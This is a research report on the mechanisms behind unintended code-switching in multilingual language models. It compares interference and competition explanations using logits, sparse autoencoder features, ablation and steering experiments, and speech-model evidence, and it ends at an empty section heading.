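# Whether interference or competition between language circuits makes multilingual models switch languages

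## What is unintended code-switching, and how can its cause be studied inside a model?

Unintended code-switching is an error in which a multilingual language model, partway through an answer, produces a word or several sentences in a language that nobody asked for. Such models, which include ChatGPT, learn from text in many languages and can answer in any of them. *Восстание машин*, an article on the Russian news site Подмосковье сегодня, relays a Daily Mail report that ChatGPT users in the United States complained of Arabic words in English answers. A Reddit user pointed out that one of these words, which appeared in a recipe, meant "low" and guessed that the recipe called for low-fat yogurt, so the model may have expressed the right meaning in the wrong language.

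Unintended code-switching has two main explanations. The first is interference, in which components shared by several languages introduce the wrong language into the output. The second is competition, in which each language has its own working components and those of the wrong language influence the output more strongly at that moment. Both explanations are about the model's internals, so testing them requires first defining what counts as an error, then having terms for the parts of the model involved.

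### Switching on purpose, on request and by mistake

People who speak several languages often mix them. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a survey of language technology for mixed-language text, defines code-switching as the alternation between two or more languages within a single utterance or discourse. According to figures it cites, about 43% of the world's population is bilingual and another 13% trilingual. A bilingual speaker who tells a story in English but quotes her grandmother in Spanish has a reason for using each language. *Code-Switching for Robots* (2026), a post on the linguistics blog Ace Linguist, contrasts this with a model's switch, which it describes as an unwanted artifact.

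Unintended code-switching occurs when a model produces words in a language that neither the prompt nor the task calls for. It excludes switches the user wants, such as when someone asks in English for three Thai greetings or requests a translation exercise.

Researchers have not settled on a name for this problem. *SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a training method against it, uses "unexpected code-switching", with "language mixing" as a synonym. In a 2025 talk, *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-centric LLMs*, Nie uses "language confusion", which also covers answers that are in the wrong language from the first word. This report uses "unintended code-switching", the term in *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, a 2026 conference paper. The target language is the one the answer should be in, and the unintended language is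 the one the model slips into. The switch point is the first token (a word or piece of a word) in the unintended language. Nie calls it the "confusion point", a name modelled on the switch points that linguists study in human speech.

The target language is not always obvious. Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026), in *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, translated 182 multi-turn conversations into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic and had the user change language partway through. When the user went back to English, GPT-5 answered in English more than 95% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Command R+ did so less than 8% of the time and otherwise kept to the earlier language of the conversation. A German answer to an English question may therefore be a model's consistent default rather than an error. Language mixing is also hard to classify in the reasoning text that some models write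 before their answer. Ace Linguist notes that suppressing it there can make the results worse, and *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026), which studies such mixing, calls the mechanisms behind it poorly understood. A switch is clearly unintended when the prompt, conversation and task all point to one language and the answer still departs from it.

### Where the error has turned up

Users have continued to report language mixing in 2026 models. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Observed Behavioral Patterns in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 Affecting Creative Workflows*, describes frequent English phrases in Chinese answers. Many were technical terms, which Chinese writers also leave in English, so some of these cases may be ordinary usage. An older complaint on the same forum, *GPT 4.1 Mixes up languages*, is harder to explain as ordinary usage. The developer asked for a label of at most five words in the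 same language as an English text and got a mixture that included Kazakh, Korean, Russian, Turkish and Japanese. The Uruguayan newspaper El País, in *Alerta por fallos recurrentes en ChatGPT*, reports Arabic, Hebrew, Chinese and Russian words in answers to users who had never selected or used those languages. On a personal blog, *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT*, Pinheiro (2026) collects cases of Chinese gambling expressions in ChatGPT conversations and programming tools, but acknowledges that they do not establish a common cause.

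These anecdotes show that the error exists in commercial models, but not how often it occurs. They probably overstate the share of slips into a foreign script, because readers immediately notice an Arabic word in an English sentence. Most of Ace Linguist's own examples are slips into a foreign script, and the blog describes most present-day slips as a single word. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of tools for examining the internals of Alibaba's Qwen models, calls the error "a low-frequency but practically important failure mode".

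Studies of models' internals use much smaller models, whose parameters (the values adjusted during training) anyone can download. Deng and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, where the last figure in each name is the approximate number of parameters in billions. Nie's analysis used Llama3-8B, and *Latent Mechanisms of Code-Switching in Large Language Models* covers Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. None of these studies looks inside a commercial model such as GPT-5.4, and whether unintended switches arise the same way there is an open question.

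### The code-switching ratio

To say whether a model switches less after some change, researchers need a count. Deng and colleagues define a code-switching ratio for one unintended language at a time. Take N prompts x₁ to x_N whose answers should contain no text in language l, and let P(xᵢ) be the model's answer to prompt xᵢ. Then

r = (1/N) × Σ I(CSW(l, P(xᵢ)))

where CSW checks whether the answer contains any content in l, and I is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The ratio is thus the share of prompts whose answers contain any text in a language that should not appear. If a model answers 400 Thai prompts and 12 of the answers have some Chinese in them, the ratio is 12/400, or 3%.

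The length of the switch plays no part. One stray Chinese character counts as much as an answer that turns to Chinese after its first sentence and stays there, so a remedy that shortened every switch from a paragraph to a word would leave the ratio where it was. (The Language Confusion Benchmark, which Nie uses, scores answers line by line instead.)

The detection method also limits which switches the ratio can measure. Existing tools cannot reliably spot a single foreign character, so Deng and colleagues detect switches by script. GlotScript identifies the writing system from the character codes, and any Han character in an answer that should contain no Chinese marks the answer as a switch. They chose Chinese, Russian and Korean as the unintended languages because each has a distinctive script. The method cannot detect switches between languages that share a script, such as English and French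 or Spanish and Portuguese. Japanese is also a problem because its ordinary writing contains Han characters. For switches into Chinese, the main experiments use only Arabic, Thai and Vietnamese prompts.

Each model answered each of those 3,446 prompts eight times, for a total of 27,568 answers per model. So many answers are needed because unintended switches are rare. In the models after ordinary fine-tuning (further training on example answers), the ratios were mostly below 1%. At a true rate of 0.5%, a set of 400 answers would contain two unintended switches on average, far too few to tell a real improvement from luck.

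### From token to logit

Suppose a user asks a model in Thai how to store cooked rice. The model answers in Thai but uses the Chinese word for refrigerator, 冰箱, instead of the Thai one, then continues in Thai.

A model processes text as tokens. According to OpenAI's help pages, quoted in El País, a token can be as short as one character or as long as a whole word, depending on language and context; the Spanish "Cómo estás" is five tokens. The model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. All languages share one vocabulary, so Chinese tokens receive scores at every step of a Thai answer, though these are nearly always too low for them to be chosen.

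Suppose that just before "refrigerator", the correct Thai token has a logit of 9, the Chinese token has a logit of 7, and no other token comes close. Each token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit, so the Thai token gets 88% and the Chinese token 12%. If something inside the model adds 3 to the Chinese logit and leaves the Thai logit unchanged, the Chinese token's probability rises to 73%. So the model can switch to Chinese even when everything that produces Thai works as before. It can also switch because the Thai logit has dropped, and the output alone doesn't show which of these happened.

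The logits come out of a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama3-8B. At each position in the text the model holds a long list of numbers, and each layer reads the list and adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. For layer l and position i, Nie writes it as

hᵢ(l) = hᵢ(l−1) + Aᵢ(l) + Fᵢ(l)

Here hᵢ(l−1) is the previous layer's output. Aᵢ(l) is what attention adds, attention being the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier positions, such as that the question was in Thai. Fᵢ(l) is what the feed-forward network adds, which is computed separately at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into logits.

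Because each layer only adds to the sum, researchers can take the sum after any layer and estimate which tokens would be most probable if the model ended there. Nie does this with a tool called TunedLens. In the rice answer, it could show at which layer the Chinese word for refrigerator first becomes more probable than the Thai one, or whether it was more probable at every layer.

The model generates every token with one pass through the same layers, and it has scored all the candidates by the end of that pass. Choosing the Arabic word therefore doesn't reduce computation at that step, contrary to a popular explanation, relayed by Подмосковье сегодня, that ChatGPT picks a foreign token partly because it needs less computation.

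### Neurons, features and circuits

The smallest component that researchers usually examine is the neuron, one of thousands of elements in a feed-forward network. Each neuron computes a value from the residual stream and adds its own fixed pattern to the stream, scaled by that value. Nie scores a neuron's importance for a given token by how much its contribution changes the token's log-probability. If the contribution raises the probability of 冰箱 from 10% to 20%, the score is ln(0.20) − ln(0.10), about 0.69.

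Neurons are awkward to interpret, because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a way around this. It is a small separate network that researchers train on a finished model's residual stream, to rewrite the stream as a combination of a few items from a very large catalogue. With x for the residual stream at one position, Deng and colleagues give the steps as

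f(x) = W_enc x + b_enc
a(x) = ReLU(f(x))
x̂ = W_dec a(x) + b_dec

The first line computes a value for every item in the catalogue, called the pre-activation. The second sets negative values to zero, giving the activation. The third adds up the active items, each weighted by its activation, to get x̂, an approximation of the original residual stream. The items are the columns of W_dec, and each is a direction in the residual stream, called a feature. Some features are active almost only on text in one language, and one would look for such a feature for Chinese in the rice answer.

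Deng and colleagues use the pre-activation because the activation loses information. For example, if the Chinese feature has pre-activations of −4, −1 and 3 over three successive tokens, its activations are 0, 0 and 3. The activation appears to jump suddenly at the third token, but the pre-activation was already rising at the second.

A sparse autoencoder describes what is in the stream at one point but not how it got there. To study that process, researchers use a transcoder, which learns to predict a feed-forward network's output from its input using a similar catalogue of features. Because the transcoder replaces a step of the computation, researchers can trace which features feed into others. In a cross-layer transcoder, features read from one layer and write to several later ones. A circuit is a set of connected units that together do one job, such as producing Thai words. *Tracing Multilingual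 Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), for example, finds consistent internal circuits for equivalent queries in different languages. All of these tools approximate the model, and a feature's label, such as "Chinese", is the researchers' interpretation of when it is active.

### Correlation and cause

Suppose the Chinese feature rises just before 冰箱 appears. This correlation has more than one possible explanation. The feature may be raising the logits of Chinese tokens. Or something else may have already favoured a Chinese word and made the feature rise as well, in which case the model would have produced the word without it. A feature that tracks Chinese subject matter could also rise in a Thai answer about Chinese cooking, whatever the language of the next word.

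Ablation separates these stories by removing the unit's contribution and letting the model carry on. Deng and colleagues subtract the Chinese feature from the residual stream in the final layer, at the token just before the switch point:

x′ = x − λd

where d is the feature's direction and λ sets how much of it to take away. They then count how many answers still switch. The ratio fell, and it fell further with larger λ. As a control they subtracted the English feature in the same way, which made little difference to slips into Chinese. Without the control one could object that any disturbance at that spot would have derailed the Chinese word.

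The formula subtracts a fixed amount whatever the feature's value was, so a large λ does more than remove the feature's contribution and pushes the residual stream away from Chinese. Deng and colleagues report that they had to lower the values a great deal to get a clear effect, and they suspect that Chinese features in earlier layers were still contributing. Their experiment is good evidence that the direction influences the switch, but weaker evidence that the switch depended on the natural rise in the feature's value.

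Nie's version of the test sets the values of 100 selected neurons for each language to zero. It adds a different safeguard by requiring the edited model to keep its fluency and its scores on general language tasks. A badly damaged model might stop switching to the wrong language simply because it no longer writes sensible text in any language.

In steering, the researcher instead adds or strengthens a feature and checks whether the output changes to match. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* reports changing the output language through a small set of features in the final layers, and *Latent Mechanisms of Code-Switching in Large Language Models* uses such interventions to compare three ways of finding the features that control language. In the rice example, steering could show that strengthening the Chinese feature is enough to make the model produce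 冰箱. It would not show that spontaneous slips happen that way, since strong enough steering can produce outputs that the model would never produce on its own.

Even a clean ablation identifies only one step in the process that causes a switch. If removing the Chinese feature restores the Thai word, the switch depended on that feature, but the feature's activation could have come from a component that Thai and Chinese share or from a separate, intact Chinese circuit that outweighed the Thai one.

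## What do interference and competition each claim, and what would each look like inside a model?

"Interference" can mean that training a model on one language makes it worse at another, or that a component the languages share causes an error in a particular answer. "Competition" can refer to Chinese competing with Thai, or to the process that keeps an answer in Thai competing with the process that represents what the answer is about. Each of these four claims would look different inside a model, and evidence for one may not bear on the others.

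### Interference in training and interference in an answer

All of a model's languages have to share a fixed number of parameters. Suppose that one parameter would work best at 0.8 for Thai and at 0.2 for Chinese. Training will set it somewhere in between, and close to 0.2 if the training text contains far more Chinese than Thai. The model then handles Thai less well than it would if it had learned only Thai. Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026), in *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, note that machine-learning researchers use the term "negative interference" when languages that share capacity during training lower each other's performance.

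This kind of damage is permanent, so it is present whether or not a Thai answer switches to another language. It could explain why a model is prone to switching, but not why it switched at "refrigerator" rather than at "rice".

Interference in an answer is more local. A unit that works for both languages correctly becomes active, perhaps because the next word should name a kitchen appliance, but it raises the score of the Chinese word more than that of the Thai one. This can happen even if training has damaged nothing. Yanuka and colleagues use the word "interference" in this sense, for an effect that arises from the context of a single input.

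Training can also make a model more prone to interference when it answers. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small bilingual models with English as the second language and one of 15 others as the first. They varied how long each model trained on its first language before English was added. They then put a first-language translation before an English sentence and measured whether the model still preferred grammatical English to ungrammatical English. The translation could strengthen that preference when the first language was similar to English, and weakened it when the language was distant. Ablation experiments suggested that the first language's structure reached the prediction through attention in the deep layers. The context of a single input thus triggered an influence that training had built up. But the experiment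 measured grammar within English and did not test whether the models switched to Korean or Thai.

An informal forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, gives cruder evidence that languages share units. Strengthening the model's Arabic circuits to at least three times their normal level made it produce German, Spanish, Polish and Dutch words. Circuits used only for Arabic should have produced more Arabic. But steering this strong can disrupt a model in many ways, so the result is weak evidence about how the model answers normally.

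### Competition between languages and competition with meaning

If the languages compete, the Thai and Chinese circuits each raise the scores of their own words, and the Chinese circuit has the larger effect at the point where the model switches languages.

In competition with meaning, the process that maintains the target language competes with one that represents the meaning of the response across languages. According to *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, switches tend to occur when the meaning process becomes too influential and weakens language control. In the rice example, the model would have a strong representation of "refrigerator" that isn't tied to any language, but too little language control to restrict its choice of word to Thai. It could produce 冰箱 even if the Chinese circuit were working normally, because that may be the next-best way to express the idea. Language control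 seems to be separable to some degree: Tamo (2026), in *LinguaMap*, reports over 98% language consistency in two models after tuning only 3–5% of their parameters.

Research on bilingual people has useful terms for these distinctions. In *Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Syntactic Transfer in Bilingual Sentence Production*, Uluslu and Murphy (2026) separate three concepts that they think researchers often confuse. Co-activation means that both of a person's languages are active at once. Language control is whatever favours the target language and suppresses the other. Cross-linguistic influence is a possible result, in which one language's structure shapes the other's. Eye-tracking studies provide good evidence of co-activation, because bilinguals often look at an object whose name in the language they are not using sounds like the word they need. Co-activation is only a precondition for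 influence, and both languages can be active without causing an error.

Uluslu and Murphy also describe an older framework, MOGUL, in which a first language can intrude either because it starts from a higher level of activation or because control is too weak to hold it back. The same two explanations are possible for the Thai answer. A strong Chinese circuit would fit competition between languages, and weak control over the choice of Thai would fit competition with meaning.

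Influence can also occur without a switch. In Danish, "Now I live in Denmark" is "Nu bor jeg i Danmark", with the verb before the subject. Learners often write "Nu jeg bor i Danmark", which has only Danish words but English word order. In learner texts that Uluslu and Murphy cite, people whose first language lacks the Danish rule made this mistake in 115 of 428 relevant clauses, compared with 6 of 63 for people whose first language has it. Evidence that Chinese affects a model's Thai therefore would not by itself show that Chinese influence causes switches into Chinese.

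### How different causes produce the same output

Suppose that in the Thai answer about rice, the Thai word for refrigerator has a logit of 6 and 冰箱 has a logit of 3. If the choice is between these two words only, the probability of the Chinese one depends on the difference between the logits:

P(Chinese) = 1 / (1 + e^(6 − 3)) ≈ 4.7%

Competition between languages would occur if a Chinese circuit added 2 to the Chinese word's logit. The logits would then be 6 and 5, and the probability of a switch would rise to 26.9%.

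Suppose the logits again start at 6 for the Thai word and 3 for the Chinese word, but a shared unit adds 1 to the first and 3 to the second. The logits become 7 and 6, and the probability of the Chinese word is again 26.9%. This is interference in an answer, since the shared unit made the error more likely even though it also raised the correct word's score.

Weaker language control might instead lower the Thai word's score by 2. That leaves the Thai word at 4 and the other word at 3, which again gives the other word a probability of 26.9%. If training on a great deal of Chinese had already left the Thai word at 4, the probability would be the same without anything unusual happening in this answer.

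The output and final logits don't show which of these happened, because many combinations of contributions could produce 7 and 6. Researchers have to trace which units contributed to each logit, then remove them. If a Chinese circuit added the 2, removing it brings back 6 and 3. If a shared unit was responsible, removing the Chinese circuit changes nothing, while removing the shared unit brings back 6 and 3 and lowers the Thai word's logit by a point.

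Interference can cause a switch only if the shared units favour the wrong language at that moment. In the arithmetic above, a shared unit that adds 1 to both words leaves the probability at 4.7%. A model can therefore contain many shared units without switching more often because of them.

Real circuits are harder to trace because they have intermediate steps. A shared unit in a middle layer might activate a Chinese feature near the end of the model, and that feature might then add 2 to 冰箱. Someone who examined only the last step would see a Chinese circuit and conclude it was competition. Tracing one step further back would reveal the shared unit. The final-layer ablation by Deng and colleagues tests only the last step.

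An attribution graph can help follow the steps back by mapping which features influenced which others between a prompt and an output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used circuit tracing on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Willison's blog post about this work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, notes that the same prompt in three languages used similar circuits. Although that result concerns ordinary answers rather than language switches, it makes a path from a shared unit to a Chinese word plausible.

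### What researchers should find under each claim

The table applies each claim to a Thai answer that switches to Chinese. Each column lists what we would expect if only that claim were true.

| Measurement | Interference in training | Interference in an answer | Competition between languages | Competition with meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual proportion | Lower in models that switch more; no special change at the switch | Falls if more shared units become active; can stay level if the same ones become stronger | Stays roughly level while the balance moves from Thai to Chinese | Falls as shared meaning units gain and Thai units weaken |
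| Strength of each language's units | Thai units weak in all answers | Thai and Chinese units can both stay normal | Thai units stay strong; Chinese units become stronger | Thai units weaken; Chinese units need not rise first |
| Timing before the switch | No build-up | A shared unit changes first; Chinese units follow, if they change at all | The gap between Thai and Chinese narrows, then reverses | Meaning units strengthen, then Thai control weakens |
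| Ablating Chinese units | Fewer Chinese words, but Thai stays weak | Little effect if the shared unit acts directly on the logits | The Thai word returns | The Chinese word disappears, but one from a third language may replace it |
| Ablating shared units | No repair, and both languages get worse | The Thai word returns | Little effect on which language wins | The Thai word returns, but the answer may lose its sense |

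A fall in the monolingual proportion just before the switch would fit interference in an answer and competition with meaning equally well, since both give shared units a larger role.

The proportion also depends on what the model has just read. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) found that when a multilingual model read text that mixes languages, the pattern of active neurons varied with the amount of mixing and depended more on the text's main language than on the language mixed in. Once a model has written 冰箱 in a Thai answer, it is also reading mixed text, so a count taken after the switch may reflect the effects of the switch rather than its cause. In the same study, the language-specific neurons for mixed text were concentrated in the final layers, so a count from the middle layers could give a different result.

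Ablating shared units is risky because models depend on them. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B often represent grammatical concepts with features shared across many languages. When they removed only these multilingual features, a classifier's performance fell to near chance across languages. Removing many such features might therefore stop a switch only by damaging the model. It would be safer to remove only the shared unit that tracing had identified and check that other Thai answers stayed intact.

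An ablation that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, because if several units do the same job, the others may be enough when one is removed. *Latent Mechanisms of Code-Switching in Large Language Models* therefore includes a knock-out analysis to study how redundantly the models represent language control.

To test for interference in training, researchers have to compare models trained on different mixtures of languages, because measurements within a single answer can't show how the model would have differed with other training data. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* makes this comparison for internal representations by retraining models with different ratios of English to other languages.

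### Signs of real competition

Any rise in the probability of 冰箱 lowers the combined probability of all other words, whether the cause is interference or competition. That drop alone is therefore not evidence of competition between a Thai and a Chinese circuit, which should leave more specific traces.

Both circuits should be active at the same time before the switch. If the Thai circuit is already inactive when the Chinese one becomes active, Chinese took over unopposed, and the question is why the Thai circuit stopped. But activity in both circuits is not sufficient evidence, because two languages can be active together in an answer without errors, as they can in bilingual people.

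The difference in strength between the circuits should also predict switches better than the strength of either one. Suppose that in two Thai answers the Chinese circuit contributes 5 to the logit of 冰箱. The Thai circuit contributes 8 to the Thai word in the first answer and 4 in the second. If everything else is equal, the second answer should be far more likely to switch. Testing this requires answers that stayed in Thai as well as answers that switched. Deng and colleagues plotted the Chinese feature's rise in answers that switched, but that curve alone cannot show whether the Thai circuit stayed strong or weakened.

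If the circuits compete, changing the strength of either one should gradually change the switching rate. Graded ablations of Chinese features by Deng and colleagues, and similar ones in *Qwen-Scope*, showed this for the Chinese circuit. In an appendix, Deng and colleagues also fine-tuned models with a penalty whenever the features of the original language, Arabic or Thai, fell below their usual average. This generally reduced switching into Chinese, Russian and Korean compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Training the models to keep the unintended language's features low reduced switching more in every setting.

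Competition predicts effects from both strengthening the intended language and suppressing the unintended one. Suppression's advantage is compatible with this. Only the difference in logits matters between two words, so lowering the Chinese word's logit by 2 should work as well as raising the Thai word's by 2, but the training method did not ensure that the two penalties moved the logits by equal amounts. A more serious limitation is that fine-tuning changes many parameters at once. Strengthening the Thai features directly at the token before a switch, in several steps, would be a cleaner test. Researchers would need to record the logits as well as the chosen words, because an intervention can narrow the logit gap considerably without changing which word ranks first.

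In a stronger form of competition, one circuit suppresses the other. Suppose the Thai and Chinese words both have a logit of 5, and researchers remove a Chinese circuit that was adding 2 to the Chinese word. If each circuit only raises the scores of its own words, the Thai logit stays at 5 and the Chinese logit falls to 3. If the Chinese circuit was also suppressing Thai, the Thai logit also rises, perhaps to 6. The Thai word's probability goes up in both cases, which is another reason to look at logits. Theories of bilingual speech commonly include suppression of the language not in use, but that isn't evidence that language models do this too.

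### Can more than one explanation be right?

In their pure forms, the two explanations exclude each other for a given switch, because only interference attributes the extra support for the Chinese word to shared units. But a model can easily combine them. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* describes features in the final layers that decode from a pivot language, which the model uses for part of its processing, into the target language. If shared circuits feed such features, a shared unit could activate the Chinese features so strongly that they outweigh the Thai ones. Interference would then be the source of the extra Chinese activity, which would produce a Chinese word through competition.

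Training can combine with competition in a similar way. In the earlier example, a Chinese circuit that added 2 raised the probability of a switch from 4.7% to 26.9%. If shared training had left the Thai word's logit at 4 instead of 6, the same addition would make the logits 4 for Thai and 5 for Chinese, and the probability of a switch would be 73.1%. The model would then switch most of the time after an increase in Chinese activity that would usually leave a model with strong Thai still writing Thai.

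If interference and competition both contributed to a switch, researchers would need to measure how much of the change in logits came from each. If tracing showed that shared units accounted for 1.8 points of a 2-point rise in the Chinese word's logit, it would be misleading to describe the switch as competition between two independent circuits, even if both were active at the end.

### Interference in speech models

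Yanuka and colleagues produced interference experimentally in speech models. They tested two recognisers, which turn speech into phonemes (the smallest sounds that distinguish words), and one text-to-speech model, which turns phonemes into speech. They gave the models utterances that change language once, such as a French sentence that ends in English. The models tended to replace sounds in one language with sounds from the other. For example, the English r in "right" could come out as a French r.

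The researchers measured the effect by counting how often a model kept the phonemes that only one of the two languages has, first with each part of the utterance alone and then with both parts together. When the other language was present, the models lost 32% to 79% of these phonemes. The loss was much smaller for phonemes that both languages share, so it was not simply a result of mixed input being harder to process.

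Phonemes that only one language has might simply be more fragile, so the researchers compared the same phoneme next to different languages. The vowel in English "sit", for instance, exists in German but not in Spanish. On clips that joined two languages, both recognisers lost a phoneme more readily when the neighbouring language lacked it. The text-to-speech model showed no clear difference.

To find the cause, Yanuka and colleagues averaged a model's internal state over recordings in each of 16 languages. The differences between the 16 averages span only 15 directions, under 2% of the dimensions of the model's internal state. They call this the language subspace. They then took recordings in a single language, A, and replaced the part of the internal state that lies in the subspace with the average for another language, B:

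h ← h − proj(h) + proj(c_B)

Here h is the internal state at one moment, proj(h) is the part of h in the language subspace, and c_B is the average state for language B. Everything outside the subspace stays the same at the point of the edit.

This reproduced the interference without any second language in the recording. The recognisers lost 86% to 88% of the A-only phonemes they had previously recognised, and the text-to-speech model lost about half. Losses among phonemes common to both languages were a quarter to a third as large. B-only phonemes began to appear. The same edit in a random subspace of equal size had almost no effect, and an edit towards a third language did not bring in B's phonemes. These controls make it unlikely that the edit caused only general damage to the models.

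The researchers then tested Whisper large-v3, a speech-recognition model that writes words instead of phonemes. Before it transcribes a recording, Whisper predicts a token that names the language. Editing the language subspace in Whisper's encoder, the part that processes the audio, lowered the probability of the correct language token by 0.45 and raised that of B's token by 0.20. Whisper predicted B for 28% of the recordings and transcribed these in B. Some of these transcripts were translations, while others spelled the sounds of A in B's script. When the researchers made the same edit but supplied the correct language token, the transcript stayed in A with few additional errors. The subspace influenced which language token Whisper predicted, and that token determined the language of the transcript.

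These experiments are good evidence for interference in an answer, at least in the speech models tested. The models compute a representation from the whole input and use it for all the languages, and this representation carried one language into the sounds of another. Recomputing it from a short stretch of input around each point removed 34% to 69% of the interference.

Some of the results look like competition, however. Moving the internal state along the single direction from A to B produced 97% of the edit's effect on phonemes that only A has, so moving towards one language within the shared subspace means moving away from the other. Whisper also had to choose one language for the whole clip when the researchers joined clips in two languages, even though the encoder still associated most moments with the right language. In 218 of 286 clips, it wrote nothing for the half in the other language.

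Another edit resembles a loss of language control. The researchers set the subspace to the average of all 16 languages, which favours none of them. The recognisers still lost about half as many of A's own phonemes as they did when the edit pointed to B. A good part of the damage therefore came from losing the information that identified the right language, even when no particular rival replaced it.

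Text models may have a similar structure. *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (2025) cites earlier work on mBERT and XLM-R in which a few components held most of the information about language, separately from meaning. But the speech results do not transfer directly to unintended code-switching. The speech models made their errors on recordings that contained two languages, where a language estimate based on the whole input pulled them away from the correct sounds. When a model answers a Thai question in Thai, the whole context favours Thai, so an estimate based on it should make a slip into Chinese less likely. The same kind of interference could cause the switch only if something first moved the model's language estimate towards Chinese without any Chinese in the text.

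## How do researchers decide which units belong to one language?

Researchers have to decide which units belong to a language before they can remove a model's Chinese units or count how many of its units are monolingual. A unit can be active on most Thai tokens and also on a few Chinese ones, so the decision depends on a measure and a cut-off. Some measures use how often a unit is active in each language and others use how strongly, and they can give different results for the same unit.

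### How often a neuron is active

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the most common measure for neurons, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through a model and counted a neuron as active on a token if its value was above zero. This gives each neuron an activation rate for every language. Dividing each rate by the sum of the rates produces shares p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to one. The entropy of these shares is the neuron's score:

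LAPE = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Suppose a neuron is active on 40% of Thai tokens, 5% of Chinese tokens and 5% of Spanish tokens. The rates add up to 50%, so the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the score is

−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.64

Low entropy means that a neuron's activity is concentrated in few languages. A neuron active in only one language scores 0, and one equally active in all three scores ln 3, about 1.10. If the example neuron were also active on 40% of Chinese tokens, its score would rise to 0.88.

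The shares don't show how active the neuron is overall. Rates of 4%, 0.5% and 0.5% also give an entropy of 0.64, although such a neuron rarely activates. Tang and colleagues therefore pooled the rates of all neurons in all languages and used the 95th percentile as a floor, which was 51.5% in LLaMA-2 70B. A neuron had to exceed the floor in at least one language, and they kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. They then assigned each neuron to every language in which it exceeded the floor. The Thai neuron in the example would not exceed the floor in LLaMA-2 70B, despite its low entropy.

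To check the selection, the researchers set the chosen neurons to zero and measured perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Removing one language's neurons raised perplexity mainly on text in that language. A variant that selected neurons by average activation value instead of activation rate separated the languages less well, and removing its Indonesian neurons also raised perplexity on Spanish text.

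Even the neurons that LAPE selects often belong to more than one language. Tang and colleagues used it to select about 23,000 neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, but the counts for the seven languages add up to about 34,500, so each neuron belongs to 1.5 languages on average. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same. GPT-4 graded the model's answers from 1 to 10, and removing the French neurons lowered the French score from 4.19 to 2.50 and also lowered the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.29.

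One of their examples resembles unintended code-switching. Without its Simplified Chinese neurons, the model answered a Chinese question in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English phrases. Weakening the target language was enough to make the model produce other languages, at least when the researchers weakened it artificially.

### How strongly a feature responds

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, instead measured how strongly features activate. (Deng and Wan also led the work on *SASFT*.) They studied features in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 sentences translated into ten languages. Because the translations mean the same thing, a difference in a feature's activity should come mainly from the language.

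A feature's monolinguality score, ν, is its mean activation in one language minus the average of its means in the other languages. A feature with a mean of 12 in Chinese, 3 in Japanese, 1 in Thai and 2 in Spanish scores 12 − 2 = 10 for Chinese, because its means in the other three languages average 2. For Japanese, the other three average 5, so it scores 3 − 5 = −2.

The score only ranks features, and the researchers treat the top one or two as belonging to the language. In most languages, the first feature scored far above the rest. Removing the top two made the model much worse at predicting text in that language but affected other languages much less. *SASFT* and *Qwen-Scope* use features of this kind when they track the Chinese feature leading up to a switch.

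Because the score averages over all the other languages, a feature that two languages share can rank high for both. If a feature has a mean of 20 in French, 20 in Spanish and 0 in the remaining eight languages, its score is 20 − 20/9, or about 17.8, for both French and Spanish. A feature with a mean of 15 in French and 0 everywhere else scores only 15, so it ranks below the shared feature. Something like this happened in Gemma 2 2B, where the second-ranked French feature in six layers was also one of the top two for Spanish.

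Researchers still commonly select units by activation strength. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026), which steers Gemma-3-12B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, selects the three features whose mean activation differs most for a language, whether higher or lower. A feature can therefore qualify because it is unusually inactive in that language.

### A noun after text in another language

A monolingual feature might only detect words of its language. To test this, Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o write five sentences per language, each ending in a noun, and replaced the noun with its equivalent in other languages. For example, they replaced "gallery" at the end of an English sentence about a museum visit with the Spanish "galería". They then compared the language features' activity on each noun alone and at the end of the sentence.

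In Gemma 2 2B, a Spanish sentence raised the Spanish feature on French and Korean nouns, though not to its level on Spanish nouns. The sentence also lowered the French feature on the French nouns and the Korean feature on the Korean nouns. Both effects were larger in deeper layers, and larger for French than for Korean. The other two models showed the same pattern.

The features therefore respond to both the word and the language around it. If the pattern holds for Thai and Chinese, the Thai feature would be partly active on 冰箱 in the rice answer, and the Chinese feature would be weaker there than on the word alone. A researcher who counted active monolingual units at that token would find some for each language. But the researchers inserted the foreign nouns and the model only read them, so the experiment does not show what happens when a model produces a foreign word.

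### Selection by strength, frequency or description

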